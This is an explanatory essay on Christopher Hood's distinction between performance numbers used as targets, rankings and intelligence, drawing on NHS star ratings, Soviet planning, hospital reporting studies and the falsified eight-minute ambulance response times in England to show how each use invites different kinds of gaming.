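# Hood's targets, rankings and intelligence: how the use of a performance number shapes gaming

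## Hood's 2007 paper and its three uses of performance numbers

Governments collect numbers on how well public services perform, such as how long patients wait for an operation, how many pupils pass their examinations and how quickly ambulances arrive. *Public Service Management by Numbers*, by the political scientist Christopher Hood (2007), distinguishes three uses of these numbers. Officials can use them as targets, by setting a minimum level and checking whether a hospital reaches it; as rankings, by listing hospitals from best to worst; or as intelligence, by reading the figures and asking what explains them. The distinction matters because the people who produce a number respond to what others will do with it. A number's "measurement regime" is the use people make of it and the consequences that follow. When the regime changes, staff may have new reasons to improve care, manipulate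 the figure, or both, even if the figure itself stays the same. Developers of artificial intelligence face a version of the same problem, since they train and judge their systems by numerical scores.

Hood (1947–2025) was a British scholar of public administration who coined the term "New Public Management", which became the standard label for a set of trends in government administration. Page and McLean (2025) recount in their British Academy memoir, *Christopher Hood*, that he took up the Gladstone Chair of Government at Oxford in 2001 and from 2004 to 2010 ran a national research programme of around 50 projects on the performance of public bodies.

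### Targets, league tables and stars

The 2007 paper came out near the end of Tony Blair's time as prime minister. His Labour government took office in 1997, and in 1998 it attached performance targets to the Treasury's funding for each spending department, in documents called Public Service Agreements. In 2001 it added a unit that reported directly to the prime minister and followed a short list of key targets. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this a "war room" approach in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. Schools were already compared publicly through league tables of examination results, which a Conservative government had introduced in the 1990s.

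The National Health Service got star ratings because the Conservatives' "internal market" of the 1990s, in which hospitals would compete for funds, had failed. A market disciplines its members by letting the bad ones close, but ministers could not let a town lose its hospital. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe star ratings as a way to put pressure on the people who ran a failing organisation without closing the local service.

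The government rated acute hospitals in 2001, added ambulance services in 2002, and covered every type of NHS organisation (or "trust") from 2003 until the last ratings in 2005. By the middle of the decade, it was rating about 600 trusts in England. Each received a single score from zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target and indicator. A small set of "key targets" decided whether a trust had failed, and a wider set of measures made up a "balanced scorecard". Trusts with three stars received public praise and "earned autonomy", meaning less inspection and oversight. Those with zero stars were publicly named as failures, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. After the first round, the health secretary called the twelve zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

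### One waiting time, three uses

Hood defined the three uses in a later article, *Public Management by Numbers as a Performance-Enhancing Drug* (2012), quoted by the American management website Business of Government (2013). Setting targets means "using numbers to set and monitor minimum thresholds of performance". Rankings "use numbers to compare performance of different units", which can range from a single employee to a country. Intelligence is the use of numbers as background information, whether by a minister developing policy, a manager deciding when to step in, or a parent choosing a school.

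Later accounts of the 2007 paper match these definitions, with small differences of emphasis. Asselineau, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2022), in *A Good Servant but a Poor Master*, add that intelligence comes without a fixed interpretation of the data. Bevan and Hamblin describe the ranking type as aggregating measures to put organisations in order. Their description covers a composite index, a single score made by weighting and adding several indicators, but a ranking on one indicator fits Hood's definition just as well.

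Suppose that at the end of March, 40 people at a hospital have waited more than twelve months for an operation. When people use this figure as intelligence, they treat it as the start of an inquiry, and nobody has decided in advance what 40 means. A manager may discover that 35 of the 40 need new hips and that the hospital has lost a surgeon. The health ministry may send money, or decide that the hospital is otherwise doing well. A patient may ask to be treated elsewhere.

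If the government sets a maximum wait of twelve months, as it did in England for March 2003, the same 40 is a failure whether or not a surgeon was missing. A hospital whose longest wait is three months and one whose longest wait is eleven months both pass. The English maximum fell to nine months for March 2004, so the second hospital would then have failed even if its longest wait was still eleven months.

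Suppose instead that the ministry publishes a list of hospitals ranked by their long waits. The hospital's figure of 40 then has meaning only in comparison with the other hospitals' figures. It might put the hospital near the top in a bad year for everyone and near the bottom once its neighbours have cleared their lists, even though nothing has changed for its own patients.

A distinction from a 1995 book by Carter, Klein and Day, which Bevan and Hood quote, helps explain why moving from one use to another is risky. The book separates indicators that work as "dials", which give a reliable reading, from the far more common "tin openers", which only prompt further questions. A tin opener is enough for intelligence, but targets and rankings need a dial because the score itself leads to praise or blame, often before anyone has asked the further questions.

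### Gaming and Goodhart's law

Bevan and Hood define gaming as "reactive subversion", which includes both "hitting the target and missing the point" and letting performance slip where no target applies. A voter gave Blair an example of the first during the 2005 election campaign, complaining that the government's target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours had made it impossible in many places to book an appointment further ahead. Appointments met the target, but patients who wanted to book for the following week were worse off than before.

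In Bevan and Hood's account, the typical "reactive gamer" broadly shares the government's goals but games the number when there is a reason and an opportunity. Wrong numbers aren't always a sign of gaming, though. When auditors spot-checked waiting-list data at 41 hospital trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 of them but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

The definition depends on the idea that a target covers only part of a service. The government gives priority to some of what the service does and leaves the rest out. Even within the priority area, some aspects have good measures, some have poor ones, and some have no usable data. Governing by targets means treating the measured part as if it represented the whole, and gaming exploits the difference between them. An official who learns that a hospital has met its target therefore can't tell from the number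 whether all is well. Care may have got worse where nobody measures it, staff may have met the target as worded while defeating its purpose, or somebody may have altered the records.

The economist Charles Goodhart had already described the general problem. According to Goodhart's law, in the 1984 wording that Bevan and Hood use, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control ...". He was writing about monetary policy, where British governments tried to hold down inflation by setting targets for the money supply. This happens because a past relationship between two quantities reflects how people behaved when nobody was using the data to control them, and they behave differently once they know that somebody is.

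Bevan and Hood illustrate this with the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A public inquiry later recommended a way of monitoring deaths in doctors' practices that would have identified him in 1988 when applied to the historical records. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him at the time. The historical death counts were a good signal partly because nobody was using them to look for murderers. They argue that if Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his murders below it, while the same monitoring cast suspicion on innocent doctors.

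Goodhart's law gives little guidance on how much pressure, or what kind, is too much. Hood's three uses can be read as an attempt to fill that gap, since "control purposes" describes a target much better than it describes a figure in a background briefing. The University of Oxford's *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management*, an official account of the work of Hood's group, presents the research as building on Goodhart and credits it with demonstrating that not all of the side effects of one use carry over to the others. Hood's own language is more cautious, and in 2012 he still presented as a hypothesis the idea that effects vary with the use of the number and the organisation's culture. The clearest statement of how gaming differs between the uses, including the view that rankings avoid some of the gaming that targets encourage, also dates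 from 2012 and not from the 2007 paper.

### The questions of 2007 and the answer

Hood asked three questions about management by numbers: what is global and what is distinctively English about it, what is old and what is new, and what researchers know they don't know about each use. His tentative answer to all three was that the special features of composite rankings "seem to be a key part" of the explanation.

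The use of performance numbers as intelligence dates back at least to the 1860s, when Florence Nightingale was publishing analyses of hospital death rates. The Soviet Union ran its economy on targets for state enterprises for some 60 years. Hood also cites Jeremy Bentham, whose plans for prisons in the 1790s included publishing their performance, and a 1916 paper on government efficiency by Frederick Taylor, the pioneer of "scientific management". Hood's example of target-setting across a whole government was New Zealand in the 1980s, which offered the Blair government a model.

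Bevan and Hamblin report Hood as arguing that the new development in the Blair years was rankings mandated by the government itself. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the school league tables, which Labour inherited. The claim is more defensible if it is about how widely the government used rankings and how it constructed them. Under Blair, official grading spread to hospitals, ambulance services and much else, and star ratings combined dozens of different measures into one published rating, whereas a school table could report examination results largely unchanged.

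Hood illustrated variation with the United Kingdom, where the central government passed power over health and education to new governments in Scotland and Wales after 1998. England kept its school league tables and ranked its hospitals, while Scotland and Wales stopped publishing league tables and chose not to rank hospitals, though they too set targets for waiting times. Hood attributed the difference to size. England is large enough to put a good deal of "relational distance" between ministers and the people who run services, whereas Scotland and Wales are "smaller societies with more tightly-linked and overlapping political and social elites". Presumably it is harder to shame a hospital's chief executive in the national press when you know him socially.

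The idea is plausible, and the limited evidence from elsewhere does not contradict it. Bevan and Hamblin note that California and Texas published school league tables, while New South Wales and the Republic of Ireland, both with much smaller populations, had passed laws against them. But these are too few cases to separate the effect of size from that of party politics or the strength of the teaching and medical professions, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

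Bevan and Hood complained in 2006 of an "audit hole" in the star ratings. Much of the data came from the organisations being assessed, and no one checked it systematically. Evidence of gaming turned up by accident, in inquiry reports and anecdotes, so it was impossible to say how much of the reported improvement was real. The composite score made the ratings more obscure, because the method for separating two-star from three-star trusts was so complicated that an organisation could have trouble working out why its own rating had changed.

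### Star ratings as a hard case for the definitions

Star ratings were both a system of targets and a ranking, and Gwyn Bevan described them in both ways. With Hood in 2006, he analysed them as "governance by targets". With Hamblin three years later, he called them a ranking system and contrasted them with the target systems of Scotland and Wales. Both descriptions are accurate because the scheme turned results against targets into a published ranking. A hospital's waiting time could be a pass or a fail in March, count towards its stars when the ratings came out, and serve as intelligence for a researcher who looked it up afterwards. Hood's categories can accommodate this if one applies them to the uses of a number and does not expect each scheme to fit only one category.

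The ambulance ratings for 2004–05 show how the conversion worked. One key target required a service to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. A service that managed more than 74 per cent got no penalty points, one between 65 and 74 per cent got two, and one below 65 per cent got six. Four points meant one star, and six or more meant none. A service at 64 per cent therefore got no stars, however well it did on other measures. A service could also get no stars by falling somewhat short on all three of its key targets.

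The star ratings were a ranking with thresholds built in. Two services that reached 76 and 95 per cent of their urgent calls in time scored the same on that target, though a league table of response times would have put them far apart. Because the key targets were fixed standards, one service could pass without pushing another down. The ratings also included a balanced scorecard. Until the final year, results on it depended on how a service compared with the others, so managers could not know beforehand what score would be good enough.

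The distinction between ranking and intelligence can also be unclear. New York State has published each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery since 1989. The reports do not rank the hospitals, but they identify statistical outliers, and a hospital listed as having an unusually high death rate is unlikely to see this as mere background information.

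## How targets and rankings create incentives to game

Economists who studied Soviet planning described the main ways of gaming a target decades before the Blair government set its targets. Bevan and Hood take three from that literature: threshold effects, ratchet effects and output distortion. Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, looked for and found all three in British government, using documents and interviews with senior officials.

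An invented example shows how incentives to game arise. A hospital department has 10 units of effort to divide between speed (s), which the health ministry measures, and care (c), which nobody measures. The true value of its work is s × c, so the work is worthless if either is zero. The staff want to maximize this value, but they also respond to penalties and prizes. Without penalties or prizes, they put 5 units into each, for a value of 25.

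### Threshold and ratchet effects

The ministry now sets a target of s = 7, with a penalty of 10 for missing it. If the department stays at 5 and 5, it ends up with 25 − 10 = 15. If it moves to 7 and 3, it gets 21 and no penalty. It therefore moves, and patients get a service worth 21 instead of 25. It stops at 7 because an eighth unit of speed would cut the value to 16 and bring no reward. This is the threshold effect, in which performance clusters around the target because nobody gains by exceeding it.

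A target can also be too hard to have any effect. At s = 9 the department would accept the penalty and keep its 15, because 9 and 1 are worth only 9. Something similar seems to have happened with the NHS standard that at least 92 per cent of patients on a waiting list should have waited less than 18 weeks. According to research reported by Medical Xpress (2023), hospitals close to the standard probably tried to meet it, while those far from it didn't. The pattern disappeared only in 2020–21 and 2021–22, when the pandemic put the standard out of reach for most hospitals. The researchers hadn't studied motives, but they warned that hospitals might be choosing patients to meet the target rather than by clinical need, since a hospital gets no credit for treating someone who has already waited more than 18 weeks.

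The department in the example has a fixed amount of effort, so any effort it takes from speed goes into care. Real staff can also work less overall. A hospital that could treat everyone within six months has little reason to do so if the maximum wait is nine, and it may not put the effort it saves into anything else.

Planners who notice organisations coasting may raise each one's target to match what it has just achieved. Managers who expect to keep their jobs then have a reason not to do too well, which is called the ratchet effect. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove, who wrote in 1958 that a wise Soviet director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980), by the economist Martin Weitzman, analyses the director's choice over many periods, where output today affects the targets of later years.

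The ratchet appears in the example if the department has 16 units of effort, so it prefers to split them 8 and 8. This year's target is 7, and each later target is the previous year's score plus one. If the department scores 8 this year, it has to score 9 and then 10 to meet its targets, and the three years are worth 64 + 63 + 60 = 187. If it holds back to 7, it has to score only 8 and then 9, and the three years are worth 63 + 64 + 63 = 190. A manager who plans to leave after the first year would score 8 and leave a successor to meet the target of 9.

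Holding back comes out ahead by only 3 because the effort withheld from speed improves care. If staff can coast instead, they have more reason to hold back, since an easy target also means easier work. A bonus for beating the target gives them a reason not to. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues model a manager who must weigh such a bonus against harder targets later, and examine the "conventional wisdom" that this manager will produce below capacity.

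Bevan and Hood expect any attempt to reduce one of the two effects to make the other worse. If the ministry sets a fixed target of 7 for every department, doing well no longer makes a department's future targets harder, so the ratchet disappears. But the department with 16 units of effort can then meet the target indefinitely without trying. To set that department a harder target, the ministry needs to know what it is capable of, and the best evidence is its past scores. Once the ministry uses those scores to set targets, the department has a reason to keep them low.

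### Output distortion

The department's move from 5 and 5 to 7 and 3 also illustrates output distortion, in which the measured part of the work improves at the expense of the rest. Soviet planners who set targets in tonnes got heavy goods that wasted materials. Transport enterprises with targets in tonne-kilometres had a reason to carry heavy loads over long distances. Quality usually suffered, and Bevan and Hood note that observers complained of its neglect from Stalin's time to Gorbachev's.

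The standard economic treatment is a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. A worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so an employer who cares about the unmeasured work may do better with weak rewards or none. The same happens in the hospital department if the ministry replaces the target with a bonus for each unit of speed. A bonus of 4 moves the department to 7 and 3, and a bonus of 10 moves it to 10 and 0. The best bonus is zero, but only because these staff already want to do good work. With lazier staff, a bonus might increase effort enough to justify some distortion.

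Bevan and Hood, drawing on Holmström and Milgrom, conclude that adding more indicators won't eliminate distortion. They argue that it remains whether the government relies on a few good measures or a larger number of poor ones.

### What changes when units compete

Suppose the ministry drops the target and offers a prize of 60 to the faster of two departments, or 30 each if they tie. Each department has 10 units of effort. If both keep 5 units on speed and 5 on the rest of the work, each gets 25 + 30 = 55. But a department that moves to 6 and 4 wins the whole prize and gets 24 + 60 = 84. Its rival then moves to 7 and 3, and so on, until both put all 10 units into speed. Each then collects 30 and produces a service worth nothing. Neither will go back to 5 and 5 on its own, because it would lose the contest and get only 25.

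Rankings remove the threshold effect, because no score is safe while a rival might beat it. They also weaken the ratchet effect, because the standard depends on other people's scores and a department that holds back falls in this year's ranking. The ratchet effect could survive in a small group whose members quietly agree to hold back. Business of Government, summarising Hood's 2012 article, reports that rankings overcome both effects but can leave strong output distortion. Its examples are teachers who teach to the test or change pupils' answers afterwards.

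The complete collapse of care depends on the numbers chosen. If the prize were below 50, half of it would be worth less than the 25 that a department can get by ignoring the contest. More generally, a ministry that sets a target of 7 has at least chosen how much speed it wants, whereas in a ranking the speed depends on how far the competitors push each other, since whichever stops speeding up first falls behind.

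Rankings have further defects that a fixed target on one measure avoids. Dixon and Hood (2016), in *Ranking Academic Research Performance*, explore these defects through an imaginary country, Metricia, whose government ranks universities by the quality and social impact of their research and funds them accordingly. They based this system on Britain's research assessment, which cost an estimated £246 million in 2014.

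The first difficulty in Metricia is that the scores are noisy. Expert assessors score 100 universities, and officials give the top quarter an A, the next a B, and so on down to D. Dixon and Hood assume that the scores are about as uncertain as those in school league tables. On that assumption, the University of Eastville, near the top, is clearly better than the University of Southville, near the bottom, but not reliably better than Westville, in the middle. A B can hardly be distinguished from a C. A university can therefore lose money over a difference due only to chance. The grades also create thresholds, as the star ratings did, so a university just below a boundary has the most to gain from a slightly better score.

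The order also depends on how officials weight the two criteria. Eastville and Northville are strong on academic quality, Southville on impact, and Westville on a mixture of the two. As the government gives impact more weight in successive rounds, Southville rises from fourth to second and Westville finishes first, although no university's research has changed. Dixon and Hood cite a simulation of real English ratings in which small changes to indicators and weights greatly altered the grades of hospitals and local authorities. If Metricia's government kept its weights fixed, the rounds would be comparable, but it could not correct a bad measure.

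Fixed weights also give universities time to learn what scores well. Each university in Metricia has a "Better Mousetraps Unit" for practical work and an "Abstract Puzzles Unit" for problems with no obvious use. Managers push the first unit to publish more academic papers and the second to show some practical relevance. They also rein in risky projects and discourage very safe ones. Eventually the universities converge on the profile with the best combined score. Universities therefore cluster around the same kind of work, rather than the same level of performance as they would under a target, and this may be worse for a country that benefits from variety. Metricia is a thought experiment, but Dixon and Hood cite studies of real education rankings that found more uniform curricula and less innovative teaching.

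### Gaming in English hospitals

Bevan and Hood first present some impressive results from the NHS. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients in English emergency departments spent more than four hours there. After reducing this share became a key target, it fell to 5.3 per cent in April to June 2004, even though more people were using the service. In March 2003, England reported that almost nobody was waiting more than 12 months for a planned operation, compared with 10 per cent of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

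In 2004/05 the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had been seen in that time. Bevan and Hood discuss this gap as a problem of measurement. It doesn't prove gaming, since patients may misjudge how long they waited. The survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients also reported an improvement.

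Other evidence points more clearly to gaming. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering, which may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other emergencies. Doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Hospitals also had to provide a bed within 12 hours for emergency patients who needed one, and staff met this target by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

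The worst documented case of output distortion was at an eye clinic in Bristol. The clinic met the target for new patients' waiting times by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The star ratings could easily fail to reflect harm of this kind. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care for adults.

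How much gaming to expect depends partly on the people who run a service. Bevan and Hood divide providers into four types:

- "Saints" report their own failures. St George's hospital trust in London twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme, and it suspended the work itself.
- "Honest triers" neither volunteer bad news nor hide it. The Bristol Royal Infirmary did not try to conceal very high death rates in children's heart surgery.
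- "Reactive gamers", such as the doctors' practices that refused advance bookings, share the government's goals but game the target anyway.
- "Rational maniacs", such as Harold Shipman, reject the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing.

A target system can work despite a few gamers as long as most providers stay honest. Bevan and Hood doubt that they will. They draw an analogy with Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. Honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and begin to game too.

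*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites studies in which between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations appeared to have gamed. These studies covered particular targets at particular times, and Bevan and Hood stress that nobody knows how common gaming was overall. They also report that the government's auditors checked data at 55 trusts and concluded that errors did not undermine the national trends. The audit is reassuring about false records but not about cases like the eye clinic, whose figures may have been accurate.

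### Gains from the four-hour target

Later research on the emergency target is more favorable. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2007) examined whether hospitals put less effort into unmeasured work or only appeared to improve on measured work. Using data from all 155 English hospital trusts, they found large reductions in waiting between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the harms critics had predicted.

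A national pattern like this can coexist with serious failures in a few places. *Lessons from the 4-hour standard in England for Australia* contrasts the result with a review of the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust that attributed a significant increase in deaths to an excessive focus on time targets. *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, a notice from the Office of Health Economics, reports another national study, in which the economist Graham Cookson found that NHS waiting-time targets reduced waits but worsened other measures of quality, such as how many patients had to return to hospital.

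The strongest evidence that the four-hour target benefited patients comes from *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018). The researchers had no systematic data from before the target and no untargeted English hospitals for comparison, so they studied the distribution of waiting times across 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013. They found a large spike in departures just before four hours. More than 10 per cent of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit, according to a summary on VoxEU. The researchers estimated the pattern without a target by fitting a smooth curve to waits well away from the limit. Compared with this estimate, patients in the affected range left 19 minutes sooner on average, or 21 minutes in the final version of the paper, published in 2023.

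Some of what doctors did to achieve this looks like gaming. They admitted about 12 per cent more of these patients to hospital than they otherwise would have, and these extra patients received so little treatment that the economists call the admissions placeholders. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent, or 0.4 percentage points. The fall was largest for the most serious conditions, where waits had shortened most but admissions had risen no more than elsewhere. Gruber and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in deaths to the shorter waits and not the extra admissions.

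A fall of 0.4 points means one death avoided for every 250 patients, which is a lot for 19 minutes, although some of them would otherwise have waited much longer. The estimate assumes that staff did not choose which patients to hurry based on how ill they were. Tests on patients' age and mode of arrival supported this assumption, and a test on sex showed only a small discrepancy. Long waits appear dangerous. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than five million English patients that linked delays of six to eight hours before admission to one extra death for every 82 patients, though an observational study can't fully separate the effect of waiting from that of being sicker.

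The four-hour target therefore seems to have encouraged gaming and saved lives in the same departments, so someone who counted only the placeholder admissions would have judged it a failure.

### Remedies

Bevan and Hood proposed making gaming harder rather than abolishing targets. They argued that nobody would want to return to the NHS of the 1990s, when patients could wait more than 18 months for an operation.

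Bevan and Hood's first remedy is unpredictable measurement. The government would publish its general standards and, afterwards, how it had assessed them, but managers would not know in advance exactly what it would measure or when. They compare this with speed cameras: drivers may know where the cameras are without knowing which are switched on. A hospital could no longer bring in extra staff just for the week of measurement. But unpredictability would not protect work that nobody can measure, such as care in the invented department.

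The second is to have an independent body audit the data, to check whether reported improvements are real and whether other services have suffered for them. The third is inspection in person, including random visits. Inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip-off from staff. Statistics alone had not exposed the problems in Bristol's heart unit, where staff were distressed by what was happening, but Bevan and Hood think a visit might have.

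In April 2020, the British government met its target of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by encouraging tests for low-priority cases and redefining what counted as a test. *Using targets to improve public services* (Davies, Atkins and Sodhi, 2021) recommends designing targets with the people who must meet them, and changing or scrapping those that don't work as intended.

Officials in the Blair years did little to put such safeguards in place. Hood found that they spent little on checking data, accepted reported gains at face value and had no coherent strategy against gaming. Bevan and Hood saw a Soviet precedent for this too. The authorities supervising Soviet enterprises had a stake in the same success indicators as the managers below them, so they often connived at gaming or even encouraged it. British ministers had promised voters shorter waits, so they had a similar reason not to look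 closely for gaming.

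## Numbers used as intelligence, and the trade-off between gaming and effect

Hospital staff have little reason to manipulate a number when nobody will reward or punish the hospital for it. If the ministry merely sends the invented department its speed score each year, the staff still divide their 10 units of effort into 5 for speed and 5 for care, and patients get the full value of 25. If the staff had misjudged the split and put 2 units into speed and 8 into care, the value would be only 16. The score could reveal that mistake, but the staff would correct it only if somebody read the score, believed it and was willing to change. Florence Nightingale, who used death rates to campaign for better army barracks, kept reminding herself that reports "are not self executive".

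Some general evidence suggests that she was right. Business of Government (2016) summarises a statistical review of 49 studies of public services, which found that merely measuring performance typically had a negligible effect. Systems that managed performance using the best practices did much better than average.

### Three routes to improvement

Bevan and Hamblin describe three ways a performance number might improve a service. In the change pathway, providers want to do well and act when they learn that they are falling short, so the number need not be published. In the selection pathway, users switch to better providers. In the reputation pathway, providers act because they don't want to look bad in public, even if they would lose no patients. Bevan and Hamblin argue that only the reputation pathway has much force.

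Scotland used clinical figures as intelligence. From 1994 its government published results for named hospitals, such as the share of stroke patients who were alive 30 days after an emergency admission. Officials stressed that nobody should use the figures for definitive judgments of quality. Mannion and Goddard (2001), in *Impact of published clinical outcomes data*, interviewed 48 staff at eight Scottish hospital trusts, from chief executives to junior doctors, and found that the figures rarely led to better care. Consultants distrusted the data, which were often more than a year old. Most of the nurse managers and junior doctors knew little or nothing about them. A clinical director said that trusts were "not really held to account at all" for the results.

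Staff mainly used the figures to support bids for funding, such as a case for a new stroke unit. At one trust, satisfactory stroke results gave the local health board a reason to refuse more. So even these figures had some consequences, and a hospital could gain by looking worse than it was. Mannion and Goddard do not report that any hospital tried this.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

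An experiment in Wisconsin compared the routes more directly. In 2001 an employers' cooperative published a safety report that listed 24 hospitals in order of performance and marked those with more deaths and complications than expected. It appeared as an insert in the local newspaper, and employers mailed it to their staff. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, randomly assigned the state's other general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. The public report was a ranking, and the private report is a fair example of intelligence in Hood's sense.

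Hospitals in the public report did more improvement work than those given private reports, which suggests that professional motivation alone was not enough. Nine months after the reports, the researchers asked hospitals which of seven kinds of improvement work they were doing in maternity care, where scores varied most. Hospitals in the public report averaged 3.4 of the seven, those with private reports 2.5 and those with no report 2.0. The difference was much larger for heavy bleeding after birth, which hospitals saw as a major cause of their poor scores. Among hospitals with low maternity scores, 88 per cent of those in the public report were working on it, against 27 per cent of those with private reports and 9 per cent of those with no report.

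In the follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) examined results after two years. Of the eight hospitals in the public report that had started with worse-than-expected maternity scores, only one still had such a score. About two-thirds of the low scorers with private reports had not improved. Patients had not moved to better hospitals, though, and only 10 per cent of people who had come across the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital. Managers had expected the report to affect their hospital's image but not its market share.

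These results favour reputation over the other two routes, with some reservations. The researchers did not randomly choose the 24 hospitals in the public report, and those hospitals may already have been under pressure from the employers who published it. Most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so patients who wanted to switch hospitals would usually have needed to switch doctors too. In an analysis that adjusted for hospital size, private reports did about as well as public ones, except when the researchers left out one large hospital whose rating had fallen.

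The public report also made hospitals defensive. Those with the worst maternity scores had the lowest opinion of its data. When Hibbard and colleagues asked hospitals in the report how their scores would improve, 15 per cent cited only changes in how they coded cases, which could make their records more accurate or more flattering.

### Heart surgery in New York

New York's published death rates for heart bypass surgery had far more influence than Scotland's reports. By 1992 the state had the country's lowest risk-adjusted death rate for the operation. According to an account that Bevan and Hamblin cite, patients did not avoid the hospitals with high death rates, and almost all the hospitals that acted on the data were ones the state had named as poor performers.

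A surgeon can lower a published death rate by turning away the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. Eighty are moderately ill, and 2 of them will die after surgery. The other 20 are very ill, and 4 of them will die if they have the operation and 8 if they don't. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 6 patients die and the published rate is 6 per cent. If the surgeon refuses the very ill, the published rate drops to 2.5 per cent, but 10 patients die.

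New York adjusted its figures for how ill the patients were, which should weaken this incentive. But as Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) point out in *Is More Information Better?*, statisticians can only adjust for what they can observe, and surgeons know things about their patients that the database doesn't record. Even a correct adjustment leaves some luck in the figures, so a surgeon who fears bad publicity from a few unlucky deaths may still prefer healthier patients. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said that published death rates had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

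To see whether this happened, Dranove and colleagues compared New York and Pennsylvania, which published similar figures, with other states from 1987 to 1994. They examined elderly patients who had bypass surgery and all elderly patients admitted with a heart attack, a group whose makeup did not depend on whom surgeons chose to operate on. After publication, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, by about 4 to 5 per cent on measures of their hospital use in the previous year, but heart attack patients did not.

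Surgeons in the two states performed more bypasses, but the increase was confined to healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital in the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. Their death rate rose in one version of the analysis but not clearly in another. One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues concluded that publication did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

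This is compatible with the fall in New York's published death rate, as the example of the invented surgeon shows. Some hospitals probably did improve their surgery, but we can't tell how much of the fall came from better care by looking only at the death rate among patients who had the operation.

Publishing performance numbers does not always have an effect, either. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020, includes a study of report cards in Cleveland in which death rates fell at nearly the same pace in the city as in the rest of Ohio.

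### The eight-minute ambulance target

Ambulance services provide a larger test because all four UK countries adopted the target of reaching 75 per cent of category A calls within eight minutes. England and Wales set the target for 2001, Northern Ireland for 2005 and Scotland for 2007. Only England tied it to star ratings.

Bevan and Hamblin tracked how many English services met this and three other standards. There were 32 services in the first year and 31 afterwards.

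| Standard | Role in star ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target until 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
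| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The services improved most on the eight-minute target, which was the main obstacle to a good rating, and not at all on the standard that the ratings ignored. The gains are therefore hard to attribute to better management in general or to extra money, since either should have helped with less urgent calls too. The decline on the third standard also looks like output distortion.

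The Welsh ambulance service never met the target. The Welsh government lowered it to 65 per cent in 2004 and to 60 per cent in 2005 instead of publicly censuring the service, which missed those targets as well. Scotland also stayed below 60 per cent, and Northern Ireland managed 51 per cent in 2005–06. English services with such results would have received no stars. Wales spent more per person than rural services in England, so it was not short of money by comparison. It also defined urgent calls in much the same way, and auditors found that English rules would have added only 0.6 per cent to the number of Welsh category A calls.

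### The spike at eight minutes

Some of the reported improvement in England was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the health service, found staff at one ambulance service changing recorded response times from just over eight minutes to just under. It then examined the records of every ambulance service in England.

The inspectors plotted how many calls each service had reached at each response time. The number should normally fall unevenly as the times get longer, with no sudden change at the eight-minute target, because traffic and distance have no connection with the target. In some services the number instead rose sharply at eight minutes and dropped immediately afterwards, which suggested that staff had recorded late calls as meeting the target.

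To test this, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. If the trend predicted 300 calls and the records contained only 150, for example, about half were missing. In most of the services with a significant jump, the actual number fell outside the range that chance would produce 95 per cent of the time. The shape of the graph also helped distinguish gaming from carelessness. One service had a spike at every minute because its staff were entering many times by hand and rounding them.

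About a third of English services had altered times in this way. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic alterations added at most 6 percentage points to a service's performance, while gains since 1999 were as large as 20 points. Most of the improvement in the worst cases could therefore have been real.

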